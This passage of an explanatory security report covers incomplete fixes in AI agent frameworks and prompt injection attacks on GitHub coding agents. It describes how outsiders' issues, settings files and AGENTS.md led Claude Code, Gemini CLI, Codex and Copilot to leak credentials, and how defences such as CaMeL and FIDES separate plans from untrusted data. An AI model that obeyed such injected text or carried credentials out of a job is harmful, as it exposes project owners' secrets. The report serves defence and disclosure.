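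There is a reasonable argument that the first fix should have covered trusted mode too. The word "trusted" suggests that the developer knows where the expressions come from, but in Langroid the model writes them, so an outsider could reach the evaluator in either mode. The first fix was incomplete if the rule was that outsiders must not be able to run code, but sufficient if the rule covered only the default mode. Testing the code cannot settle which rule applied.

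The evaluator was one of five fixes that Garware checked by testing a version from before the fix and one from after it.

| Framework and component | Missing check | Rule broken in | No violation seen in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid, file tools | Path stays in the permitted folder | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
| Langroid, expression evaluator | Expression can't reach general functions | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
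| Langroid, tool dispatch | Request comes from an authorised sender | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
| Agno, Python tools | Path stays in the permitted folder | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
| CrewAI, file-writing tool | Path stays in the permitted folder | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

All five fixes worked against the inputs that Garware tried. But Garware only varied the input in these tests and didn't look for other routes through the code to the same flaw, so the fixes may have missed one. Garware had also reported the flaw in Langroid's file tools and used that case only to calibrate the method.

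### How often are fixes incomplete in ordinary software?

*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) has the best figures for open-source software in general. It covers the 25,113 CVEs that the US National Vulnerability Database had linked to open-source patches by May 2025. Of these, 1,646 (6.6 per cent) had more than one patch. Three researchers read all 1,646 records to find out why, and put some in more than one category.

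| Reason for several patches | CVEs |
|---|---|
| Several branches or projects needed the fix | 830 |
| The first fix was incomplete | 641 |
| Developers updated documentation or tests separately | 128 |
| The first fix introduced a new bug | 119 |
| The flaw was in several places in one branch | 30 |
| Developers issued a workaround before the full fix | 16 |

Incomplete fixes affected 39 per cent of the CVEs with several patches, and 2.6 per cent of all CVEs in the study. The most common reason for a second patch is harmless, since a project that maintains versions 4 and 5 of its software has to patch each one.

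An incomplete fix can fail because of a small detail. In CVE-2012-0038, a flaw in a Linux file system, the first patch rejected any count above a maximum. But the code stored the count in a form that could turn a very large number negative, and a negative number passed the check. The developers corrected this 18 days later. This was a reopened path because the attack used the same code and the new check failed to stop it.

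The 30 CVEs with flaws in several places most closely match a missed sibling path. Qi and colleagues note that a vulnerability report often describes only one line of attack, so developers patch that first and find the others later. For some of the 30, the developers may have divided a complete fix into small patches, which is good practice in Git.

A fix can also add a new flaw. A patch for another Linux flaw, CVE-2018-7191, added a check on device names, but its author misunderstood how the checking function reported success, so the patched system rejected most valid names. Qi and colleagues found that when a first patch introduced a new vulnerability, its author was nearly always a founder, core developer or early collaborator. This suggests that inexperience isn't the main cause, though it doesn't show that such people make more mistakes than newcomers, because they probably write a large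 share of security patches.

The study gives the time between the first and last patch for 518 of the incomplete fixes. It was less than a day in 336 cases (65 per cent), and some of those first patches may never have reached users in a release. In 37 cases, it was more than a month.

The figure of 2.6 per cent is a rough guide at best. The study counts patches under a single CVE, so it wouldn't connect PraisonAI's second flaw to the first, which has a different CVE number. It also can't include incomplete fixes that nobody has noticed. Both omissions make the figure too low. But the figure also includes the quick corrections, which make it too high as a measure of how often users install a fix that doesn't work.

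Qi and colleagues also tried to predict which fixes were incomplete, using seven existing models for detecting vulnerable code. Each model was right less than half the time, whereas labelling every sample vulnerable would have been right 57 per cent of the time. But these models were small and specialised, and the study left out large language models because their training data might have included the CVE records.

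### Can AI tools write a complete fix?

Ma and colleagues tested AI repair tools on LiLCVE, their dataset of 41 model-dependent flaws and 75 others. They combined five repair agents with four models to make 20 pairings. They gave each pairing a description of the flaw, with any hints about the fix removed. Two of the agents can repair only Python code, so those two attempted 35 of the 41 model-dependent flaws.

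Ma and colleagues counted a repair as successful only if the software still built, blocked every test attack and worked normally. They tested variants of each original attack, so a patch that stopped only the reported version could fail. PraisonAI 4.6.31 would have passed a test that only repeated the attack in the first report.

On average, the pairings repaired 25.8 per cent of the model-dependent flaws, 10.8 percentage points below their average for the other 75. The gap was much smaller for the best pairing, the agent OpenHands with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. It repaired 22 of the 41 model-dependent flaws (54 per cent) and 42 of the 75 others (56 per cent).

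Ma and colleagues argue that the gap is real because it remained when they adjusted for the repair agent, the programming language, the severity of the flaw or the year. Without adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for model-dependent flaws as for the others. The ratio rose to 0.78 when they adjusted for all the factors together, so those factors may explain a good part of the gap. They give no confidence interval for the adjusted ratio.

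The failures are more informative than the success rate. Of 571 failed attempts on the model-dependent flaws, 102 produced no usable patch. That leaves 469, which divide as follows:

- 219 kept the software working but left at least one attack possible.
- 120 stopped the attacks but broke something the software was supposed to do.
- 130 failed in other ways, such as not building or failing both sets of tests.

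The first two groups, patches that passed only the security tests or only the functional tests, make up 72.3 per cent of the 469 failed patches. Ma and colleagues describe this figure as an average share of generated patches, but it covers only the patches that failed.

One of the repair agent's failed fixes, for the LlamaIndex flaw involving database queries, rejected any query that contained a dangerous word. This blocked harmless queries in which the word was just the name of something in the database. The developers' own fix avoids this because it relies on the database to determine what a query will do, instead of checking for particular words.

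Another involved ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program that displayed the model's output in a web page without making it safe first. The repair agent added the missing step to the code that prepares ordinary messages, which stopped three variants of the attack. But messages that already had a certain format left that code before reaching the new step. The agent had missed a sibling path, just as PraisonAI's developers had. The human developers put their fix in the code that displays messages, which every message has to reach.

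Newer models would probably do better. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had the lowest success rate with four of the five repair agents. But stronger models' patches will still need tests that cover more than the reported attack to check whether they are complete.

### Is agent software worse?

Nobody yet has enough evidence to say that flaws come back after a fix more often in agent programs than in ordinary ones. A fair comparison would need programs of both kinds, similar in age and popularity, and would have to trace each later flaw back to the earlier fix, even if the original and later flaws had different CVE numbers. Qi and colleagues' figures can't be used for one side of this comparison, because their method wouldn't have linked the successive flaws in PraisonAI, Langflow or Langroid.

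The known cases in agent software are also a biased sample. People wrote about OpenClaw's repeated errors and the repeated patches to Claude Code's GitHub workflow because the problems had come back. People rarely write papers about plugins whose first fix worked. Without knowing how many fixes worked, we can't tell how often they fail.

There are still reasons to expect more incomplete fixes in agents. Garware points out that agent frameworks often have several routes to the same sensitive operation, such as two ways of loading a tool, and each route needs the check. The correct patches in LiLCVE also tended to be longer for model-dependent flaws, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14 for other flaws, though the typical patch in both groups changed only one file. A longer patch gives developers more chances to make a mistake, but it could also mean they were more thorough.

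Most agent frameworks are only a few years old, and their developers are still deciding what the security rules should be, while older projects have had more time to settle theirs. If many of the later flaws are reclassified behaviour, the rate may fall once the rules are settled.

### When the record gives the wrong fixed version

Few users read a patch before installing it. Most compare their version with the one an advisory lists as fixed, or rely on a scanner to do it. If the listed version is wrong, they can remain exposed without warning.

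The file-writing tool in CrewAI, another framework for building agents, shows how this happens. The tool was supposed to write only inside a chosen folder, but it didn't check where the path really led. The flaw's CVE record, CVE-2026-37007, links to the code change that fixed it but doesn't list a fixed version. Other databases gave an inferred range of affected versions, up to the pre-release 1.10.2rc1, which implied that any later version was safe.

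Garware tested version 1.11.0, a later stable release, and found that the tool still wrote outside the folder. Version 1.11.1 blocked such writes. A company that had upgraded to 1.11.0 could therefore have received a clean report from a scanner that used the inferred range, even though its agents could still write files outside the folder.

The official record in this case was incomplete but not wrong, and those who filled the gap made the mistake. Garware doesn't claim that 1.11.1 was the earliest fixed version, because there were untested pre-releases in between. The tests of this tool also ran only on Windows. When the paper came out, Garware had not yet reported the error to CrewAI's maintainers or the database.

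PraisonAI's records have a smaller error of the same kind. They list 4.5.139 as the version that fixed the first flaw, but Garware opened the published packages and found that the check first appeared in 4.5.140. Someone who upgraded only to 4.5.139 would have had no protection on either path.

In October, Langflow's developers released versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on the same day, but only 1.13.0 fixed the four flaws. A user who preferred to stay on the 1.12 series could have installed that day's release and still had all four. Sources also disagree about which versions the authentication bypass affects. IBM lists 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, while the developer of a public testing module for the bypass lists 1.5.0 to 1.11.4. IBM's range is safer to follow because it is wider.

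Some users can't upgrade, so they copy individual patches into their own version and depend on CVE records to list the right ones. Qi and colleagues found 127 CVE records that included both the change that caused the flaw and the change that fixed it, with no label to tell them apart. Another record, for CVE-2022-2522, links to the wrong patch. When a user pointed this out, the vendor replied, "I don't care much about the bookkeeping", and the record stayed as it was.

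A record can also leave out a patch that the others depend on. The record for CVE-2023-40173 lists two patches but omits a change the developers made between them to how the database stores email addresses. The later patch validates the email field, so someone who copies only the two listed patches may end up with a program and a database that don't match.

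## Why do rival products share the same flaw, and when does a vendor call it a flaw?

One company's fix doesn't change its competitors' products. In 2026, researchers repeatedly found much the same weakness in agents from rival companies. Some of the best-documented cases involve coding agents that run unattended on GitHub projects.

GitHub Actions runs a job when something happens in a project, such as a stranger opening an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A workflow file specifies what starts the job and what it does. Maintainers can put an agent in a workflow to label new issues or review pull requests. The agent usually has access to a key for the model and a token for the project, and nobody is there to approve its tool calls.

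### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, assisted by Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published a prompt injection attack called "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Each agent combined the three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" in a single job: it read text an outsider had written on GitHub, had access to credentials, and could post its results where the outsider could see them.

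Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically, while Copilot started only after someone assigned it the attacker's issue. GitHub had also added three protections outside the model: it filtered the settings the agent could see, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network access. Guan reported getting past all three, according to ThreatCluster's copy of the original post.

Anthropic had known about the problem since October 2025, when Guan reported it through HackerOne, which handles such reports for companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* says Anthropic asked whether the attack could also expose GitHub tokens, and it could. In November Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid Guan $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first dismissed the report as a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce,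 then paid $500 in March and classified the weakness as a known architectural limitation.

The repairs were modest. Anthropic removed one of its agent's tools, and Google added cautionary text to its agent's instructions. Guan objected that Gemini's agent still had the same tools, and that Anthropic should have allowed only the tools a security review needs. The objection seems right to me, since cautionary text doesn't limit what a misled model can do.

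### The patches behind CVE-2026-54316

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, presented a similar study of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat security conference in August. Meged tested each agent in its vendor's own GitHub repository, with the default configuration. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that no vendor could therefore blame a customer for misconfiguring the agent.

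Anthropic patched Claude Code three times over about three months, because Meged kept finding another way to get credentials out of the job.

1. **Running commands.** Claude Code had 23 checks on the commands its agent could run without approval. They examined a command's text, but Git interpreted part of the text in a way the checks didn't cover. Anthropic removed most commands from the automated agent.
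2. **Reading files.** Meged reported that the agent could still read files outside its project. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model, meaning the set of attacks a product is designed to resist. After Meged showed that credentials could leave the job as a result, Anthropic closed the channel they had left by.
3. **Fetching web pages.** The agent's web tool had advance approval for all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. The approval therefore covered pages an attacker controlled, and requests to them could carry information out. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

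Only the web tool's flaw received a CVE number, CVE-2026-54316. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) shows that GitHub, acting as the numbering authority, reserved the number on 12 June and published the record on 23 June. Wiz dates Anthropic's advisory to 13 June. Automatic updates had already delivered the fix by then, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). Meged's findings first appeared in the press in late July, and the full account followed at the conference, so most users had the patch well before the details were public.

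The web tool had been open in this way since version 0.2.54, so the earlier patches didn't create the flaw, which gave credentials another way to leave the job. The file-reading report is closer to existing behaviour reclassified as a flaw, since Anthropic acted only after seeing what the reading made possible.

### What failed in Gemini CLI and Codex

Google tried to keep credentials away from Gemini's agent by removing them from the process that ran its commands, but another process still held them, and the system didn't isolate the two. A list of permitted commands also failed to restrict what the agent ran. Google rated the flaw 10.0, the highest severity. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Google then changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when it runs unattended, even though the change would break some existing set-ups.

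OpenAI had separated duties more carefully in one of its workflows, which ran Codex in two stages. The stage that read a stranger's issue had no access to the project's token, and ordinary code checked the answer it passed on. But both stages worked in the same folder, and Codex treats a file named AGENTS.md there as instructions. Nothing checked whether the untrusted stage had changed that file before the stage with the token loaded it. OpenAI split the work into separate jobs that don't share a folder, and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input.

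| Agent | Reported | What was missing | Vendor's change | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | April | Separation of strangers' text from credentials | One tool removed, warning added | None |
| Gemini CLI Action | April | The same | Cautionary text in the agent's instructions | None |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | April | The same | None reported | None |
| Claude Code | August | A limit on which pages of an approved site the agent could fetch | Fixed in 2.1.163 | CVE-2026-54316 |
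| Gemini CLI | August | Isolation of the process holding credentials | New trust model for unattended runs | CVE-2026-12537 |
| Codex | August | A check on instructions left by an untrusted stage | Separate jobs and folders | None |

### Copied code, a shared standard or the same habits?

A flaw can spread among the users of one product through copied code. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action, the package that runs the agent in a workflow. It also describes a badly configured example workflow that Anthropic supplied, which passed its mistake on to the projects that copied it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the action's own repository used the same workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that downloads it. Anthropic fixed the core flaw within four days of RyotaK's report in January and strengthened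 the action further through the spring, up to version 1.0.94.

Attackers exploited variants of this mistake before RyotaK's article came out. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* describes a February attack on Cline, another programming agent. Someone compromised its Claude workflow, stole a token for publishing updates, and released a malicious version that stayed available for about eight hours.

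This doesn't explain why Google's and OpenAI's agents had similar trouble. Neither study reports that the vendors copied code from each other, and the flaws were in different components. But rival agents do rely on some of the same underlying programs. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) counted eight Git-related flaws across seven agents, four of them unpatched at the time.

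A common specification doesn't explain the GitHub cases either, because no standard governs what a programming agent should do with a stranger's issue. The shared platform is a more likely explanation, since GitHub Actions lets an outsider's post start a job that has credentials, and all the vendors built their agents to run in such jobs. But the platform doesn't force vendors to combine outsiders' posts with credentials, as OpenAI's repaired workflow shows.

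The remaining explanation, which both researchers prefer, is shared design habits. In Meged's version, one part of a product labels something safe, and another part later relies on that label while holding more power than the original decision allowed for. This fits all three products in the August study, but it also fits many other flaws, including the one in Hardy's compiler, so it is nearly too general to test. Guan and Meged were also looking for a pattern across vendors, and their reports focus on the products where they found it.

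More specific similarities are better evidence. Anthropic and Google both recognised the danger of exposing credentials, but each protected only one route to them. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code kept a job's credentials from its command tool but not from its file-reading tool, a flaw Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.128. Google made nearly the same mistake when it hid credentials from one process but left them accessible in another.

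Like OpenAI's Codex workflow, Claude Code's GitHub Action trusted files that an outsider could have written. In February, Tenable (2026) reported that the action took its settings from the pull request under review and started any MCP server those settings named without asking for approval, so the person proposing the change could choose what ran. OSV (2026) lists this flaw as CVE-2026-47751 and says the fix restores the settings from the project's own branch before the agent starts. OSV gives 1.0.74 as the fixed version and Tenable gives 1.0.78, so the later one is the safer choice.

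Separate teams, apparently without shared code, made the same specific mistakes, much as five organisations did with server-side request forgery and four vendors did with plugin pins in Plugin4Shell. This is probably because all these agents began as tools for a developer at a keyboard. In that setting, it is convenient for the agent to read its settings from the project folder, approve harmless-looking actions in advance and use the developer's credentials. The vendors then ran the same programs in jobs that strangers could start. An unattended agent can't ask for permission, so it needs even more advance approvals than one with a user present.

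However, in a July white paper summarised by Hyrax (2026), Alex Plaskett of the security company NCC Group found that the permissions and sandboxes of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex differ so much that no single assumption about configuration holds for all three. A fix for one agent may therefore not suit another, even if both have the same kind of flaw.

### Who accepted the risk?

Plaskett also found that vendors and researchers disagree about where intended behaviour ends and a vulnerability begins. In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each received a report about how long a user's approval of a project folder lasts. Antunovic says in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that all three closed it without a fix, Anthropic as "Informative", OpenAI as "Informational" and Google as "Won't Fix". Antunovic criticises the decision but concedes that the behaviour is by design.

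The vendors have good reasons for their position. People use a programming agent because it can change and run a project's code, and a person has to decide whether to trust each project because that depends on information the software doesn't have. If every successful prompt injection counted as a product defect, every current agent would be permanently defective, and the label wouldn't help users decide which product to avoid.

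Operators' choices also affect the risk. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that, in some set-ups, GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from pull requests that come from forks. A maintainer may have to choose a less protected set-up before an outsider's pull request can reach a credential.

Codex is probably the vendors' best example. It loaded AGENTS.md as designed, and the danger came from a workflow that let an untrusted stage write to the folder. An operator who kept the stages apart would have been safe with the same version of Codex. On this view, OpenAI was right to repair its workflow and document the risk, and there was no faulty release to list in a CVE record.

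But the operator here was OpenAI. The people who build Codex had set up a careful two-stage workflow and still overlooked the file, so it's hard to expect a volunteer maintainer to notice it. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it used the badly configured workflow in its own repository. Underhill reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows could still be exposed, because OpenAI fixed only its own repository.

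Researchers also dispute that operators agreed to the risk. The security blog securityv0 argues that a maintainer who adds a review agent has not authorised it to follow commands in the title of a stranger's pull request. Meged told the Black Hat audience that people who deploy an agent "inherit every assumption that the developer made for you", and advised them to read the defaults rather than the documentation. Many of those assumptions are in the program's code, so an operator could study every available setting and still not find them.

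Documentation can help, but only if people see it in time. Anthropic now warns on its page for Claude Code Security Review that the action is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is only for trusted pull requests. securityv0 treats the warning as proof that Anthropic knew of the danger and shipped the unsafe default anyway, but Daily AI Bites lists it among Anthropic's responses to Guan's report. If that is right, Anthropic didn't ignore its own warning, but anyone who had already installed the action would have had to reread the page to learn of the danger.

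Vendors' decisions divide roughly by whether the user gave approval. Anthropic accepted Tenable's report, in which the action started a server without the approval that Claude Code normally requires. It rejected the report about folders, where the user had given approval and the dispute was over how much that approval should cover. Skipping a required check is clearly a defect, but a check that the user passed without understanding it is harder to classify, and the vendor has an interest in calling it consent.

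Even so, vendors sometimes change what they count as a flaw. Anthropic first called a file-reading problem out of scope, then patched its consequences, and Google redesigned a default that it could have called the operator's responsibility. Vendors can also reach a firm judgement on a borderline case. In July 2026 Wiz disclosed GhostApproval, a flaw in six programming assistants that let a malicious project lead the agent outside its workspace. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it critical or high and fixed it.

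The consent argument is weakest for unattended agents. A developer who opens a folder is at least asked and can say no. In a GitHub job, the only consent comes from whoever installed the workflow, perhaps months earlier, and that person couldn't have known what a stranger would post.

### The dispute over local MCP servers

OX Security and Anthropic had a similar argument in April 2026 about a part of MCP that many products share. To start a local server, a host runs a program named in its settings. The official development kits supply a function for this, which runs whatever command it receives. OX Security called this a design flaw because developers had built products that let an outsider influence the settings and so choose the command. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected, left it to developers to control what they passed to the function, and declined to change the protocol.

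Anthropic has a good technical argument. The function is meant to start a program, and the kit cannot distinguish a useful server from a harmful one. Nearly every programming language has a similar function, and nobody treats its existence as a vulnerability. A built-in list of permitted programs would block legitimate servers and give little protection if it included any program that can run arbitrary code. MCP's security guidance also calls for clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it.

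OX Security's best argument is that the problem is easiest to fix in the official kits. If many teams misuse the same function, better documentation probably won't stop the next team from doing so. A change to the kits would reach all of them, including developers who never read the guidance, and could require developers to opt in to the risky use. Padilla's proposal to turn authentication on by default rests on the same reasoning.

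I think Anthropic is right that the function isn't a vulnerability in itself. The product that lets an outsider choose the command is missing a check, so that product should get the advisory and the fix. But this doesn't answer OX Security's point about defaults. "Expected" means only that the designers intended the behavior, which can still lead many developers into the same mistake.

This is also the clearest case of a shared specification spreading a risk. Every host that supports local servers has to start programs, so it needs to control who can choose those programs. The specification creates that need, but each developer has to add the check separately and can forget to. The Tenable flaw is one example, in a product made by the company that created MCP.

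### What follows when there is no CVE

Severity evidently didn't decide which of these two flaws users would hear about. Anthropic rated Guan's finding 9.4 but issued neither a CVE nor a public advisory for it. The flaw in Claude Code's web tool scored 6.0 and did get a CVE.

A CVE prompts other organisations to respond to a flaw. After the record for the web tool appeared, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rated the flaw Moderate and traced it to a Red Hat product that includes Claude Code. The Nixpkgs security tracker's *Claude Code* (2026) opened an entry for people who install the program through Nixpkgs, a collection of Linux software. Neither organisation needed to hear directly from Anthropic or Novee, because both follow the public records.

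None of this happened for the three products in Comment and Control. As with the plugin pins, scanners had no record to work from, and The Next Web points out that a company's security staff also have nothing to track without an advisory. Users who had pinned one of these actions to an older version were worst off, because they were not notified to update the pin. Anthropic paid Guan in November 2025, and the public account came five months later.

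The vendors can point out that the system suits some of these products badly. When a company runs an agent as an online service, it can update the software for everyone at once, and customers have no version number to check against a vulnerability record. Automatic updates have much the same effect on programs that run on people's own machines. The Next Web agrees that there is no established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents, but doesn't accept this as a reason for silence, since a stolen token does the same damage however it was stolen.

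An advisory can be useful even without a perfect fix. It could list the affected set-ups, describe the vendor's changes and recommend removing credentials the agent doesn't need. Anthropic's documentation already does part of this, but scanners don't check documentation, and most people don't read it if their workflow still runs.

A CVE record can also understate a problem. The record for CVE-2026-54316 covers only the web tool, and its middling score reflects that one step. A maintainer who read only the record would not learn that the CVE followed two other patches, or that Meged had taken credentials from Anthropic's own repository.

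## What would close a whole class of flaw?

Each of Anthropic's three patches to Claude Code closed one way for credentials to leave the job, but the agent still read strangers' text while it had access to them. Some remedies go further and remove an error that one program keeps repeating. A few could remove a whole class of flaw from any program that adopts them, though they usually have greater drawbacks.

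| Remedy | What it can remove | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for the reported attack | One instance | Little, until the next report |
| One shared check | One program's repeated error | Rewriting every route to use it |
| Tests of the security rule | Incomplete fixes for that rule | Somebody has to state the rule correctly |
| A plan that outside text can't change | Outside text adding privileged actions | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
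| Isolation and least privilege | Much of the damage, though not the flaw | Access the agent may need |
| Human approval | Actions the user recognises as wrong | The user's attention |
| Automated auditing | Many single instances | Computing time and maintainers' time |

### One check in place of many

Developers can sometimes close a class of flaw by abandoning the interface that makes it possible. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 40,000 MCP server repositories and saw three familiar defences against hostile arguments: passing arguments separately instead of building a shell command, allowing only listed values, and checking where a path leads. They consider separate arguments the strongest defence, because there is then no shell to run an injected command. The other two fail if the list is wrong or the code changes the path after checking it.

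All three still rely on each developer to remember them. With a shared check, the file server's editing, renaming and deleting tools would all have to access the disk through a single function that checks the folder. If a developer later added a copying tool, the check would apply to it automatically. This works only if tools can't bypass the function. PraisonAI had a chokepoint for loading code, but there were other ways to load code without going through it.

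The evidence for shared checks comes from cases like these, since nobody has compared similar programs with and without shared checks. A shared check can also spread its author's misunderstandings, such as OpenClaw's trust in senders' names, though developers can then correct them in one place.

A standard or an official development kit could add a check to many programs at once. That would have helped with plugin pinning, where four vendors all left out the same comparison. Sun and colleagues suggest that MCP could validate the arguments of every call, limit what each tool can reach, and track untrusted values as they move through a server. Limits on each tool look the most useful. A general filter for known attack patterns can't account for which folder a particular server should protect, and it might block a harmless note that quotes a command. A standard also has to make its checks mandatory,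 but MCP's authorisation rules are still optional.

Acharya and Gupta compared 12 existing defences with their list of 23 attack types and found that none covered more than 34 per cent of the list. Their own design combines access control, signed tools, information tracking and run-time checks, and they give it a theoretical coverage of 91 per cent. These percentages weight rare and common attacks equally. The comparison is a fair argument for combining defences, but it doesn't measure how many attacks any defence would stop.

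### Tests written for the rule

A test of the file server's security rule would get the list of tools from the server, so that any tool added later would also be tested. For each tool that writes, the test would try a path inside the project folder, which should work, and then several that lead outside it. Finally, it would check the disk, because a tool can report an error after writing the file.

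Such a test is easy to run once somebody has written it. There is little direct evidence for it, and the clearest case is still Garware's reconstruction of PraisonAI, though ToFu's results also support testing tools against their stated purpose.

A test can also preserve a mistake by requiring the wrong behavior, as OpenClaw's old test for Telegram usernames did. It would help if someone other than the original developer wrote down the rule being tested, but the test would still cover only the routes that its author identifies or that the server's tool list includes.

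### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A misled model can make a valid call that the user didn't want, and neither a shared check nor a better test helps with that. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) addresses this problem. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed it in 2025, building on Willison's 2023 idea of dividing an agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes a planner that writes a program in a restricted form of Python and a quarantined model that has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

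Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the information on all job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The agent can query a database and send Slack messages and email. One applicant's application form includes a line asking for the data to be emailed to an outside address.

1. The planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program with three steps: fetch the records, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to Julie on Slack.
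2. The interpreter fetches the records and stores them in a variable. The planner never sees them.
3. The quarantined model reads the records, including the applicant's line, and returns a summary. The line may mislead it, but it has no tools to call.
4. The interpreter tags the summary with its origin, because it was made from the records.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might ask whether Julie may see applicants' data.
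6. The program ends. It never contained a step that sends email, so the agent sends none.

The tags apply Hardy's lesson about the compiler by keeping a value connected to the authority somebody has over it. They also address attacks that don't change the plan. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to an address in a document, a stranger could have changed the address without adding a step, and only the policy could have stopped the message.

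CaMeL leaves some attacks possible. The applicant's line could still make the summary misleading. If the program contains a choice, such as replying only when a message is urgent, outside text can influence which branch runs. CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so an attacker who poisons one can reach the planner, the one model that was supposed to be protected. A host would have to vet the descriptions separately.

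### What CaMeL costs

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences against an automated attacker that revised its text up to six times, learning only whether each attempt had worked. On the three main sets of tasks (banking, Slack and travel), the attacker succeeded against CaMeL in at most 1.8 per cent of cases with any of the five models. Filters did much worse. With GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but let through 28.0 per cent of the revised ones.

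CaMeL also prevented models from completing many ordinary tasks. With no attack present, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2 per cent of the tasks without CaMeL and 40.4 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 63.2 to 28.1 per cent. The drop was largest on the Slack tasks, where Claude Haiku 4.5 went from completing 20 of 21 to completing 5.

Some of those tasks require the planner to read outside content before it can write the steps, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. For example, one user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list kept on a web page. Ma, Li and colleagues call such requests "action-open" because the user leaves the choice of action to outside content. These requests were the easiest to attack in agents without a defence. With GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5 per cent of action-open cases, against 43.3 per cent where the user had specified everything.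 CaMeL therefore gives up some of the tasks that are hardest to make safe.

Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Many failures occurred because agents committed to a plan too early. In some, an agent asked for data on one machine or period, received data on a similar one, and carried on because its program had no step to check for the difference. Developers also had to document the format of every tool's results so that the planner could write code for data it wouldn't see.

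In a separate security test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test showed no security benefit to offset that model's loss of usefulness. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so GPT-5.5's perfect score is weak evidence that it doesn't need CaMeL.

### When one agent instructs another

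The few attacks that still succeeded in that test all crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on CaMeL, used the request about Julie to show how this happens. They split the work among a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinator put the summary, which included the stranger's text, inside its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole instruction as its user's request and added an email to its plan.

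They also proved that the problem can arise in any team where agents call one another as tools and at least one tool returns untrusted data. The agent that reads the data either calls another agent or is called by one. If it calls another, some request will make it pass on what it read as part of an instruction. If it is only called, its caller can call it once, then again with an instruction built from the first answer. In both cases, outside text reaches a planner as though the user had written it. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough to carry out such requests, and it shows that a dangerous request exists, not that users often make one.

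The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, and the interpreter rejects the instruction if any part of it depends on a tool's output. The other carries data that the receiving planner can't read. No attack in the test succeeded, but the fix lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

This protection depends on the interpreter tracking every dependency, but the interpreter can miss some. Suppose a program starts with "approved" set to false and changes it to true if a document contains an approval. If the document contains none, the value stays false and may keep its trusted label, even though the document determined the outcome. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits it. The trusted interpreter is small compared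 with a language model, and programmers can repair it, but a flaw in it affects every task.

### Labels and the Rule of Two

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2025, also tracks where information comes from, but it lets the model plan as it goes. Every piece of data has one label for how far to trust its source and another for who may see it. FIDES can put a stranger's text in a variable the planner doesn't see, and a separate model can answer a narrow question about it, such as a yes-or-no question. If the planner reads the text itself, the planner's context takes on the text's less trusted label. FIDES then blocks any tool call that the policy allows only from a trusted context.

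This approach, known as information-flow control, can reduce task completion less than a fixed plan does. A related design called ROPE allows a sensitive argument only if its value can be traced to the user. On a harder set of open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 per cent without ROPE and 43.3 per cent with it, while the adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 59.1 to 2.9 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell further, from 36.7 to 25.0 per cent. AutoDojo, the study that reports these figures, shares several authors with ROPE, so an outside test would be welcome.

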